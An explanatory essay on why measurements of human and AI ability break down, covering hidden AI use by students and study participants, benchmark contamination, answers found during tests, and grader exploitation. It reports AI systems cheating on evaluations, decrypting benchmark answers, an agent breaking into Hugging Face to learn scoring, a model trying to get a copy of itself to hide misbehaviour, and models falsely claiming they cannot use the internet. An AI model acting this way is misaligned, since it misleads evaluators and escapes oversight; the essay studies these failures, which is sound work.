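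A separate Brown committee on AI in teaching published its first report in July. Brown had appointed the committee in early 2025 (Brown University, 2026), so it wasn't a response to Serrano's class. Three-quarters of the 105 faculty members who gave feedback were worried about students cheating with AI. The committee recommended updating the academic codes to guard against misuse, but also advised faculty to "de-emphasize punishment" because nobody can check for AI use with complete accuracy. Serrano will no longer set take-home exams or count homework towards the grade.

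### Fewer take-home exams

Princeton University had already begun to move away from take-home finals. It scheduled 168 in spring 2025 and 49 in spring 2026, a fall of 71%, according to figures from The Daily Princetonian that Topaz and Bahl cite. The UCLA Faculty Association's *Straws in the Wind* (2026) notes that Princeton's economics department now holds all its finals in person. In May 2026, Princeton's faculty voted to put proctors in every exam room, ending a 133-year-old tradition of unsupervised exams under an honour code.

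Some students had lost confidence in take-home exams too. In Princeton Alumni Weekly's *What's Foul and Fair When Students Use AI?*, one student described a take-home exam in a difficult engineering class where the average was surprisingly high. He strongly suspected that many classmates had used AI, and he said many of his friends now prefer not to take courses with take-home exams.

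## Measuring people who no longer work without AI

A university can bring students back into an exam hall to see what they can do without AI. AI researchers also need people who work without it, but often can't supervise them. To show that a model programs as well as a professional, an evaluator needs a human baseline, which is the measured performance of people on the same tasks. To find out how much AI helps, a researcher compares people who use it with a control group that doesn't. Developers also train and test models on labels from people, such as whether a comment is offensive or which of two answers is better.

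Hidden AI use distorts these measurements in different directions. If people in a human baseline secretly use AI, they look more capable and the model looks worse by comparison. If a control group uses AI, its results move closer to those of the group given AI, so AI looks less helpful than it is. If labellers copy a model's answers, the model's measured agreement with people will be too high, because some of the labels are its own answers.

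### Labels from crowd workers

Many labels come from crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay on platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 estimate by Veselovsky and colleagues that as many as 40% of Mechanical Turk workers had used a language model to summarise texts. That estimate is old and comes from a task that chatbots do especially well, so it is a poor guide to how many labellers use AI today. But Asher and colleagues were still warning in 2026 that chatbots undermine crowdsourced research.

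A label is harder to check than an essay because it may be a single click, with no wording for a detector to examine. Zhang and colleagues instead build on peer prediction, which scores workers by how well their answers match other people's. Two workers who copy the same chatbot will agree nearly all the time, so the researcher who commissioned the labels also has a chatbot label the questions, and counts only the agreement that the chatbot's labels don't explain.

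Take all the comments that the chatbot labelled "toxic". A worker's score on them is

score = P(agreeing with a colleague about the same comment) − P(giving the same answer as a colleague about a different comment)

Suppose honest workers call 70% of these comments toxic, and two honest workers agree about the same comment 80% of the time. Their answers on two different comments match by chance 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), so they score 0.80 − 0.58 = 0.22. A worker who copies the chatbot says "toxic" every time, which matches an honest worker's answer 70% of the time whether or not the two are looking at the same comment, so the copier scores 0. Two copiers always match each other, on the same comment or on different ones, so they also score 0.

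Nobody knows which workers in a real dataset cheated, so Zhang and colleagues replaced some of the workers in existing datasets with simulated cheaters. Some copied a model on every question, while others answered at random or nearly always gave the most common label. When the copied model was GPT-4, the method's AUROC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 across four labelling tasks. On the task where people chose which of two chatbot answers they preferred, no competing method got above 0.70.

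An AUROC of 0.85 is too low to justify refusing to pay someone. Some of the real workers scored below the average cheater, perhaps because they got difficult questions or because they had also cheated. The method also works best when the researcher correctly guesses which model the cheaters used, and it protects much less against people who form their own opinion first and then blend it with the model's.

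The method could also become less effective as models improve. Honest workers score well only because they agree with each other in ways the chatbot doesn't predict. GPT-4 was the strongest model in the tests, and a current one may predict people's judgments much better. If it predicted them perfectly, honest workers would score 0 too. For now, the scores seem most useful for judging a whole dataset or deciding which labels to collect again, since neither use requires accusing anyone.

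### Keeping a control group away from AI

Researchers can control much more when participants work on site. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience to attempt five tasks over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

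The researchers supplied the laptops and phones, and for the internet group they blocked AI services on the devices and on the network. The block included the AI summaries in search results, which people can read without choosing to use AI. Participants could read discussion forums but not post in them, and they had no email or messaging, so a friend couldn't pass on a chatbot's answer. The two groups worked in separate spaces. Staff who assessed the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

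None of this could stop someone from asking a chatbot at home, which the rules also forbade. In an exit survey, 4 of the 76 people in the internet group said they had used AI tools for help with the study, in at most a quarter of sessions. Leaving them out didn't change any of the conclusions.

To see how much such leaks matter, suppose 40% of people succeed with AI and 20% without it. If 30% of the control group secretly uses AI and benefits fully, the control group's success rate rises to 26%, and the measured benefit falls from 20 points to 14. In general,

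measured effect = (1 − c) × true effect

where c is the share of the control group that uses AI as much as the treated group does. Four people out of 76 would shrink the effect by about 5% even if they had used AI throughout. Some others may not have admitted breaking the rules, but c would have to be very large to hide a large effect.

Hong and colleagues were also right to keep the four in their main analysis and exclude them only as a check. People who break the rules may be more motivated or struggling more than others, and removing them from only one group would make the groups less comparable.

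The trial found no significant benefit from AI. Only 4 people in the AI group and 5 in the internet group completed the main sequence of tasks. Those small numbers are a much bigger problem than the leaks, because the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When the researchers later pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

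Asking participants whether AI helped would have been a poor substitute for a control group. Between the second and eighth weeks, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while people with AI became less convinced that it was helping.

### Developers who would rather not take part

Professional programmers have misjudged the effect of AI too. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a METR trial in which 16 developers worked on 246 tasks from their own software projects. The developers listed the tasks in advance, and the researchers randomly decided for each one whether AI was allowed. They used screen recordings to check that the developers followed the rules. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, but the developers had expected AI to cut their working time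 by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%.

That result applies to the tools of early 2025. In August of that year, METR began a new trial with 57 developers, including 10 from the first one. Returning participants took 18% less time with AI and new participants took 4% less, but both estimates were compatible with no effect. METR (2026) concluded in February that the data gave an unreliable signal, mainly because developers had become unwilling to work without AI.

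More developers declined to join a METR study that would require them to do half of their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to accept the restriction.

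Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand. AI makes no difference to six of them and cuts the other four to two hours each. This reduces the total from 100 hours to 68, a saving of 32%. If the developer withholds three of the four tasks where AI helps, the researchers measure a saving of 11%, from 70 hours to 62. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true benefit.

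The estimate in the example is far too low even though the developer never uses AI secretly. Some developers also left tasks unfinished when they had to do them without AI, and one finished none of their no-AI tasks. Others had trouble recording their time because they worked on something else while an AI agent was running.

METR considered several other designs, each with its own weakness.

| Design | What it can estimate | Main weakness |
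|---|---|---|
| Randomly allow or forbid AI for each task a developer submits | The effect on those tasks | Developers withhold tasks where AI helps a lot |
| Randomly allow or forbid AI for each developer, for every task | The effect on a developer's work as a whole | More people refuse to join, and the estimate is less precise |
| Give everyone the same task, with or without AI | The effect on that task | The task may not resemble their normal work |
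| Ask people how much AI helps | What they believe | Beliefs can be badly wrong |

METR also surveyed 349 technical workers and reported the results in May 2026. Their median estimates were of a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in the value of their work, though METR said there were reasons to doubt gains that large. METR asked about value separately from speed, which METR (2026) defines as the raw difference in how long tasks take. A developer who uses AI to build a chart in one hour instead of ten has worked ten times as fast. But if the chart wasn't worth making by hand, the gain in value is small.

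### Comparing one model with another

*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a study design that METR piloted in November and that doesn't require anyone to work without AI. Every participant had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same program for fine-tuning a model. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the results that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

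This avoids both selection problems. Developers who dislike working without AI have no reason to stay away, and the researchers choose the task, so developers can't withhold any. But the pilot compares how fast people work with two different models, not how fast they work with and without AI. If Opus 4.6 makes people g times as fast as they would be without AI, Fable 5 makes them 1.8g times as fast, but the pilot doesn't measure g. The 1.8 figure also comes from a single task, so it could be quite different for other work.

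Researchers could chain such comparisons together, starting with an old trial that had a real control group and then testing each new model against the last. But the errors would multiply. If three links each overstated the gain by 20%, the total would be 73% too high. The original trial would also have to date from when developers still agreed to work without AI, and their tasks and skills may have changed since.

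### Human times as a measure of AI

Some measurements can't avoid unaided people because human performance is the unit. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed rating a model by its time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time. The length of a task is the time it typically takes a person. In the usual version, the probability that a model completes a task of length t is

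p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the model's time horizon and β controls how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t = h, the probability is 50%. If every human time in the data were twice as long, every model's horizon would double too, although the models hadn't changed.

METR's test suite has contained about 230 tasks. Some of its figures for how long the tasks take people come from timing them, and others are estimates (METR, 2026). Timing more people gets more expensive as models manage longer tasks. For a single timing of a 24-hour task, an evaluator has to pay a skilled professional to work without AI for three eight-hour days, and many such professionals don't want to do so even for an afternoon. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that models' capabilities are getting harder to measure.

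*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons to see how much errors in the human times matter. METR uses the average time of the people who succeeded, so if one person finishes a task in two hours and two others give up after six, METR records two hours, although most people would need longer. Taking failed attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

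An error in the same direction on every task could matter more. People differ a lot in how fast they work. If METR's participants were all faster or slower than typical professionals by about that much, the horizons would be wrong by a factor of 2.3, and a reported horizon of 10 hours could actually be anywhere from about 4 to 23 hours.

The horizons' doubling time was much more stable, changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This makes sense because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same number doesn't affect the doubling time, though an error that grows with task length would. ErnestScribbler couldn't check whether METR had used stronger people for its harder tasks, which would cause that kind of error.

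Hidden AI use could be another, since people may be more tempted to use AI on a three-day task than on a ten-minute one. Suppose the best model's horizon really grows from 1 hour to 16 hours in a year, which is four doublings, or one every three months. If hidden AI use halved the recorded human times for the long tasks only, the horizon measured at the end of the year would be 8 hours. That is three doublings, or one every four months, so AI progress would look slower than it was. There is no evidence that this has happened in METR's data.

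Even perfectly measured human completion times would be an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were nearly all equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute time horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

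The choice of human baseline also matters. People often fail at long tasks, so a model that succeeds half the time may already be more reliable than they are. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* looks for the longest tasks on which a model still beats the success rate of METR's human participants. By that measure, time horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's usual measure over the same period. The faster figure is a less reliable forecast because it depends heavily on how often people failed, and someone paid to attempt a stranger's task may give up sooner than they would at work.

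### The case for letting people use their tools

Unaided skill may be the wrong thing to measure if it is this hard to find people who work without AI. One developer told METR that going back to working without it was like walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. An employer who tests how well that developer programs without AI is measuring something the developer may never do on the job. Sarah Elaine Eaton, who studies academic integrity at the University of Calgary, expects writing by people and AI together to become normal, and argues that older ideas of plagiarism no longer fit it.

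Dawson and colleagues' view that validity matters more than cheating partly supports the same conclusion. If a mark is meant to show what a student can do with AI, using AI doesn't threaten its validity. The University of Sydney has built this into its rules by dividing assessments into secure ones, which staff supervise, and open ones, in which students may generally use AI. Staff therefore don't have to police a ban they can't enforce, but the secure assessments have to cover everything the university claims its graduates can do alone.

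The main reply is that people need skill to notice when AI is wrong. *Engineering interviews in the era of agents*, by the software company Elicit, calls reviewing AI-written code an increasingly important skill and says it is obvious when a candidate lacks it. Hong and colleagues suggest that their novices may not have known enough to recognise bad answers or ask the right follow-up questions. On one task, where the models often made mistakes, the AI group requested supplies sooner than the internet group but was no more likely to request the right ones.

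The trial is limited evidence for this because nearly all the participants were beginners. Those with more biology experience didn't benefit significantly more from AI than the others, but that comparison can't show how an expert would have done.

Checking an answer is also a different skill from producing one, so a test of unaided programming is only indirect evidence that someone can review AI-written programs. An examiner could test reviewing directly by giving candidates a set of AI answers, some with planted errors, and counting the errors they catch and the correct answers they reject.

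Another reply is that tools fail or become unavailable, and people who depend on them then can't work. How much this matters depends on the job. A hospital has good reason to check what a nurse can do when the computers are down, while a marketing agency can probably wait until they are working again. Becker and colleagues' trial points to a less obvious danger, that a tool can slow people down without their noticing. Finding that out requires measuring how fast they work without it.

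### When the model does as well alone

A test that allows AI has a further problem if the AI can do the test without the candidate. Tristan Hume, who leads a team at Anthropic that makes the company's software run faster, describes the team's hiring test in *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*. Since early 2024, more than 1,000 candidates have completed a take-home task in which they speed up a program for a simulated computer chip. Anthropic let them use AI, as they would at work, and hired dozens of them.

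Earlier versions of Claude, the company's own model, outscored more than half of the applicants, and Claude Opus 4.5 then matched the best ones within the two-hour limit, according to The Decoder. An applicant who understood nothing about the problem could now use Claude to hand in an excellent solution.

Suppose one applicant in five is strong, and that 80% of strong applicants and 20% of weak ones pass a test. Half of those who pass are then strong, so the test helps the employer choose. Once a model can pass by itself, everyone who uses it passes, and only one in five of those who pass is strong, the same share as before the test. The scores may all be accurate measures of aided skill, but they no longer help the employer choose between people, although the difference between a strong and a weak engineer may still matter a great deal on a project that takes months.

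People working with AI can even be slower than AI alone. Anthropic compared two teams on four tasks that both completed. The team without AI took 361 minutes and the team with Claude took 181, so AI seemed to halve the time. A later model, Claude Opus 4.7, did all four alone in under ten minutes. Part of that gap exists because the team had used an older model. But on tasks like these, a test that rewards speed would favour candidates who hand the whole job to AI and don't check the result.

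Anthropic has revised its hiring test three times. The newest version has unusual constraints inspired by programming puzzles, which are harder for Claude because they look less like the code it was trained on. Unlike trap questions, which are meant to catch people who copy from AI, this kind of test is meant to make copying useless. It can work without anyone watching the candidate, but only until a model can solve it. Elicit's new take-home challenge worked until Opus 4.5 came out and solved it more or less on the first attempt.

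Strange puzzles also make the test's validity less certain. The original task resembled the job, so doing well on it was fairly direct evidence that someone could do the work. An engineer who is good at ordinary optimisation may be bad at puzzles, or the other way round, so an employer who changes the test has to check again that its scores predict job performance.

An employer who wants to keep a realistic task could instead measure what the candidate adds to the model's work. The employer would first give the task to the best available model alone, several times and with reasonable instructions, and use its results as the baseline. If the model usually scores 85 and a candidate working with it scores 87, the 2 extra points may be luck. If the candidate scores 97, the 12 extra points probably reflect their own judgment, provided nobody else helped. The employer would have to measure the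 baseline again whenever a better model comes out, and choose a new task once the model's score approaches the maximum.

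## AI test scores that are too high

An employer who uses a model's test score as a baseline for candidates needs an accurate score, but the score may be too high. The model may have seen the questions or answers in its training data, which is called contamination. It may look up the answers during the test, usually by searching the web. Or it may exploit the grader by getting the scoring program to record a pass without doing the task. Each problem needs its own check. Cutting off internet access stops a model from searching the web for answers but not from recalling them from its training data, and writing new questions doesn't help if the model can read the answer file.

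### Questions in the training data

Developers train models on vast amounts of web text, and most benchmarks are on the web, so some contamination is almost unavoidable. But contamination doesn't always raise scores. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) found contamination rates of 1% to 47% on six multiple-choice benchmarks. Contamination generally raised accuracy on two of them, ARC and HellaSwag, but had little effect on MMLU, a popular test covering 57 subjects.

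Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, reached a more alarming conclusion about MMLU after testing six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, all now well behind the best. They first searched the web for 513 of the questions and counted a question as contaminated if the results contained the correct answer and at least 30% of the question's eight-word sequences. By this definition, 13.8% were contaminated. Those questions are easy to find online, but this doesn't show that any model learned them. The researchers also estimate that contamination added about 4 points to accuracy, but they calculated this by multiplying accuracy by the contamination rate and a fixed 0.4 rather than measuring it.

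They then had GPT-4o reword 100 other questions. When the new version described the key things indirectly instead of naming them, average accuracy fell from 61.5% to 54.5%. The drop could mean that models had memorised the original wording, or that they found the indirect version harder to understand. GPT-4o didn't do worse, perhaps because it had written the new versions. The size of the drop is also uncertain, because it is 7.0 points when averaged over the models but 11.5 when averaged over the subjects, and the two should nearly match.

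In the last experiment, the researchers removed a wrong option or a single word from each question and asked the models to supply it. They flagged 72.5% of questions as memorised on this basis. That is probably far too many, because language models are good at predicting missing words. If the other options are "north", "south" and "east", a model can suggest "west" without having seen the question. Reddy M and Karmakar compared the models with random guessing, but a fairer comparison would use questions that had never been online.

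### Old questions and fresh ones

A more direct check is to write new questions of the same kind and see whether the score falls. Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 published questions correctly, but only 680 of 1,000 new ones. The gap is 12 percentage points, with a 95% range of about 8 to 16, so chance is unlikely to explain it. If each set had only 100 questions, the same gap would have a range of about 0 to 24, and chance might explain it.

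The new questions may also be harder. To find out, the tester could give both sets to older models whose training ended before anyone published either set. If these models score 5 points lower on the new questions, difficulty explains about 5 of the 12 points and leaves 7 unexplained.

Those 7 points don't mean that 7% of the old questions leaked. Without any leak, the model would have scored about 73% on them. A leaked answer helps only with questions the model would otherwise have missed, so if m is the share of questions that leaked, a is the accuracy without leaks, and the model always gets leaked questions right,

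excess = m(1 − a)

An excess of 0.07 with a = 0.73 gives m = 0.26. About a quarter of the questions would have to have leaked.

The 7 points could still have another cause. The new set may have more wrong answers in its marking key, use a format the model handles badly, or ask about recent events. *AntiLeakBench* (2024) builds questions from facts that changed after a model's training data ended, and compares them with questions about older facts. The model can't have memorised the new answers, but unless the tester supplies the new facts, a lower score may only show that they weren't in the training data.

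Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, turned this comparison into a statistical test. They give a group of reference models both the original benchmark and a second one, then fit a curve H that predicts a model's score on the original from its score on the second. For a model that scores S on the original and R on the second,

excess = S − H(R)

In one illustration, a model scores 60% on the second benchmark. Reference models at that level score about 37% on the original, but this model scores 72%, an excess of 35 points. Subtracting 60 from 72 would give only 12 points, which understates the excess because the second benchmark is much easier. To judge whether an excess could be luck, ConStat repeats the calculation many times on random resamples of the questions and the reference models.

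Dekoninck and colleagues tested ConStat on 61 models that they had deliberately trained on test questions or rewordings of them. When the second benchmark used new questions, ConStat flagged 98% of these models and estimated fairly accurately how much their scores were inflated. When it used reworded questions, ConStat flagged 89% of the models trained on the original wording. A model that has learned the substance of a question can often answer a reworded version too, so a good score on reworded questions doesn't rule out training on the test.

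ConStat found that Mistral-7B's 39% on GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, was about 8 points higher than expected. When it compared GSM8K with a different mathematics test, it found an excess of 36 points for Phi-2, a small Microsoft model. GSM8K lets a model write out its reasoning, while the other test required an immediate choice between options. Dekoninck and colleagues suspect that this requirement held Phi-2 back, so the excess is probably not due to leaked questions. As with students' supervised and unsupervised scores, the result depends on how comparable the two tests are. It also depends on the reference models, because if most of them have seen the original questions, their inflated scores become the norm and ConStat finds nothing unusual.

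### Answers found during the test

In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied AI systems that search the web over many steps before answering. They gave one such agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, questions from six medical benchmarks and examined the pages it opened. For nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, a medical exam benchmark, the agent opened pages containing both the question and its answer. On a question from another benchmark, it found the answer on Chegg, a homework site, then abandoned its own reasoning and used that answer instead.

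Search raised the agent's MedMCQA score from 72.5% to 87.3%. When the agent found a leaked answer, it was right about 98% of the time. If it would have got 72.5% of those questions right without search, the leaks added about 6 of the 15 points and ordinary research added the rest. This split is rough because the agent might have answered some of the leaked questions through ordinary research anyway, and those questions may have been harder than average.

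Wang and colleagues put the inflation at up to 4 points. That figure comes from 149 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. It appears to be the difference between the agent's score on all 149 (24.8%) and its score on the 77 for which its searches turned up no suspicious sites (20.8%). But the agent found the answer to only three of the 149, which could add at most 2 points. On MedMCQA, the agent instead did better on questions where no suspicious sites appeared. Presumably it searches longer when a question is hard, and so comes across more suspicious sites. The researchers assumed the two groups of questions were equally difficult, which seems wrong.

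How often leaked answers turn up also depends heavily on the agent. On MedQA, another exam benchmark, Tongyi DeepResearch found answers to under 3% of the questions, while Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions.

Using the web isn't cheating in itself, and banning it would make a test of a research agent pointless. A sensible criterion is whether the same method would work on the questions the score is supposed to represent. A doctor with a new patient can look up a treatment guideline, so finding one is part of the ability being tested. No web page gives that particular patient's diagnosis, so finding the answer key is a leak. In a programming test, a model can fairly read the documentation. Downloading a later version of the software that already contains the fix is cheating, because nobody has yet fixed the bugs the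 model will face at work.

It is harder to judge cases where an agent finds the article a question was based on. BrowseComp tests whether an agent can find obscure facts online, so finding the source article is the task itself. In a test of medical reasoning, the source article might give the agent half the reasoning.

Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* reports that the model got the answers to 11 of the benchmark's 1,266 problems from material about the benchmark. Most came from papers and blog posts that the model found by ordinary searching. In two cases, the model worked out which benchmark it was taking, then found the encrypted answers and decrypted them. The Decoder reports that both the encryption method and the password were in publicly accessible code. The 11 problems account for less than one percentage point of the score, but they show that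 encrypting a benchmark's answers no longer protects them if the password is public.

An evaluator can catch leaks like these by saving every search and page and having people or another model read the record. Wang and colleagues used a language model to check whether each page gave away the answer. On one benchmark where people had labelled the leaks, the model caught 83% of them with no false positives. On another, about 95% of its flags were right. Wang and colleagues also recommend running agents in a sealed environment without access to benchmark material, though an evaluator who blocks too much no longer measures how well the agent searches.

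### Why OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the project's code and a description of the problem, and writes a fix. Hidden tests then check whether the fix works. OpenAI released the benchmark, but its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) explained why the company had stopped reporting scores on it.

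Some of the tests made scores too low. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't consistently solved in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, which means that at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems are seriously flawed. Some tests required details missing from the problem description, such as a particular function name, and others checked for features the description didn't include. Epoch AI had earlier been confident that only 5% to 10% of the problems were flawed, but its *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

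Contamination made scores too high. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns about each problem. All three could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem descriptions in detail. Gemini did so for one problem when given only its ID number. GPT-5 could see the answers and might have revealed them, so OpenAI used another model to check for this in the strongest cases.

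The two faults are connected. If a test requires a function name that the description leaves out, a good programmer will usually fail it, but a model that remembers the original fix can pass. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, it recalled which software version had introduced a setting that the description didn't mention. Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 points, while the best published score had risen by only 6 points in the previous six months. OpenAI didn't measure how many points contamination added overall, but better recall could easily account for a gain that small.

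OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, on which it had found much less contamination. It withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Human reviewers judged 34% to be broken. The best models were passing 80% of the tasks, so the broken tasks they passed must have made up at least 14% of the benchmark. Some tests were too lax and accepted incomplete fixes, but the reviewers gave that as the main fault in only 9% of tasks. The models must have passed other broken tasks by guessing or remembering what the tests required.

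### Private test sets

OpenAI now wants benchmarks written privately by experts. A private test set prevents developers from training on the questions by accident, but outsiders can't inspect it for faulty tests like those in SWE-bench. If the model runs on its developer's computers, the evaluator has to send the questions there, so they can stay private only if the developer agrees not to keep them or train on them.

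Developers can inflate a score without seeing any questions by submitting many versions of a model and keeping the one that scores best. This selects partly for luck on that test. Dekoninck and colleagues found that three top models on a public leaderboard scored about 9 points too high on GSM8K, and suggested this kind of selection as a possible cause. Evaluators can limit the effect by restricting how often each developer may submit, or by confirming the final score on a second set of questions.

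### Exploiting the grader

A model can exploit the program that marks its work even when the questions are new and private. METR counts a model as cheating when it improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) reports that an AI system reviewing GPT-5's reasoning "detected many cases of the model cheating".

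Such reviews work best when the cheating takes some thought. METR gave models clues to problems they couldn't otherwise solve. When a model had to reason in writing to use a clue, an automated monitor could almost always detect this from the reasoning. A model may be able to take a simpler shortcut without writing anything that reveals it.

By June 2026, cheating had made one model's score almost meaningless. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its time horizon and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR normally counts a cheating attempt as a failure, but it also calculated the time horizon in two other ways.

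| How METR treated cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Too long for the tasks to measure reliably |

Suppose a model honestly solves three of ten long tasks, honestly fails two and cheats on five. Its success rate is 30% if the cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success and 60% if the evaluator leaves those five tasks out. Leaving them out assumes that the model would have honestly solved 60% of them too. If it cheated because it was stuck, 30% is about right, but if it cheated because that was quicker, it might have solved all five honestly.

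Leaving out the attempts in which the model cheated also left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. METR didn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement, and relied on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to conclude that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals. Counting cheating as failure is still the best default, because it doesn't credit the model with work it didn't do. But it underestimates what the model can do, and an evaluator who needs a better estimate has to close the loophole and run the task again. Clearer instructions may also help, since METR thinks the wording of a task affects how often models cheat.

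Agents may also look outside the test for information about how they are graded. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and found that their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

METR warns that future models might cheat as much but hide it better, so a fall in detected cheating wouldn't necessarily mean that models were cheating less. OpenAI reported one incident in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

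### Passing the tests without finishing the job

A score can also mislead without any leak or cheating, because the test covers only part of the job. To pass SWE-bench Verified, code only has to pass some automated tests. A project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, also care whether the code is readable and whether it breaks anything else.

METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 AI-written changes without telling them who had written each one. The changes came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. To adjust for the maintainers' strictness or inconsistency, METR divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes approved would score 50%.

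After this adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected about half of the changes that passed the automated tests. The models scored on average 24 points lower when judged by maintainers than by the automated tests. Some rejections were for poor style, but in other cases the change broke other code or didn't solve the problem.

The 68% baseline is uncertain because it comes from only 47 changes. The true rate could be from about 54% to 80%, which would put the adjusted score in the example between 43% and 63%. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human changes and been more willing to approve them.

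METR doesn't conclude that the models couldn't write acceptable code. Each model had one attempt, while a human programmer usually gets comments from the maintainer and revises. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the style problems. The benchmark score may therefore accurately measure how often a model's first attempt passes the tests, but be a poor estimate of how often a maintainer could use that attempt.

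## AI test scores that are too low

A model that gets only one attempt, as in METR's study with maintainers, may score below its ability. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model showed in a test and what it could have shown. Evaluators can't measure this gap directly, because nobody knows the best result a model could give, but they can find its minimum size by retesting under better conditions. If a model scores 40% with a plain prompt and 65% once the evaluator gives it a command line, the gap in the first test was at least 25 points.

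### Ordinary causes of a low score

The format in which a model has to answer can also create a gap. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) initially found that all 12 of its newly trained models did worse on commonsense questions than before training, by about 3 points. It then repeated the same 300 questions, asking for only the letter of the answer. The new models scored 1.7 points higher than the original model, and the paper withdrew its finding. Asking for only a letter wasn't better in general, though. On logic questions, it lowered the original model's score to 29.6%, below the 33% expected from guessing.

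Other failures come from habits a model picked up in chatbot training. METR lists models that do part of a task and suggest that someone else finish it, models that wait for a confirmation that never comes, and models that say they can't use the internet when they can. It suggests looking at the easy tasks first. If a model often fails those, the problem is probably the set-up, since a real limit on ability should show up mainly on hard tasks.

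A model's score depends on how the evaluator counts refusals. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Anthropic's safeguards blocked some of the prompts in independent tests of Claude Fable 5. An evaluator could count a blocked prompt as a failure or pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Suppose Fable 5 answers 72 of 100 questions correctly, gets 18 wrong and refuses 10. Its score is 72% if refusals count as failures and 80% if the evaluator leaves them out. If Opus 4.8 gets 6 of the 10 right, the combined score is 78%. The 72% fairly describes what a customer gets without the older model. None of the three figures shows what Fable 5 could have done with the 10 questions it refused.

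The evaluator may also stop the test too early. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models far more tokens than testers usually allow. On Humanity's Last Exam, raising the limit from 64,000 tokens to 5 million added about 12 points on average. On FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, raising it from 1 million to 10 million also added about 12 points, but the researchers used only 12 of its problems, so the gain was between one and two problems. Scores on HealthBench, which tests medical advice, and SWE-Bench Pro rose by only 0.3 points.

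### Better prompts and more attempts

Rewording the prompt is the easiest remedy and the least dependable. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tried sixteen sets of opening instructions, along with worked examples, on several models. Each model responded to different ones, and text with no apparent connection to the task sometimes raised a score. An evaluator who tries only one or two prompts can easily miss the one that works.

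Repeating the test is more predictable. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model has a 20% chance of success on each attempt (p = 0.2) and gets ten attempts (k = 10), the chance that it fails all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so it has about an 89% chance of succeeding at least once.

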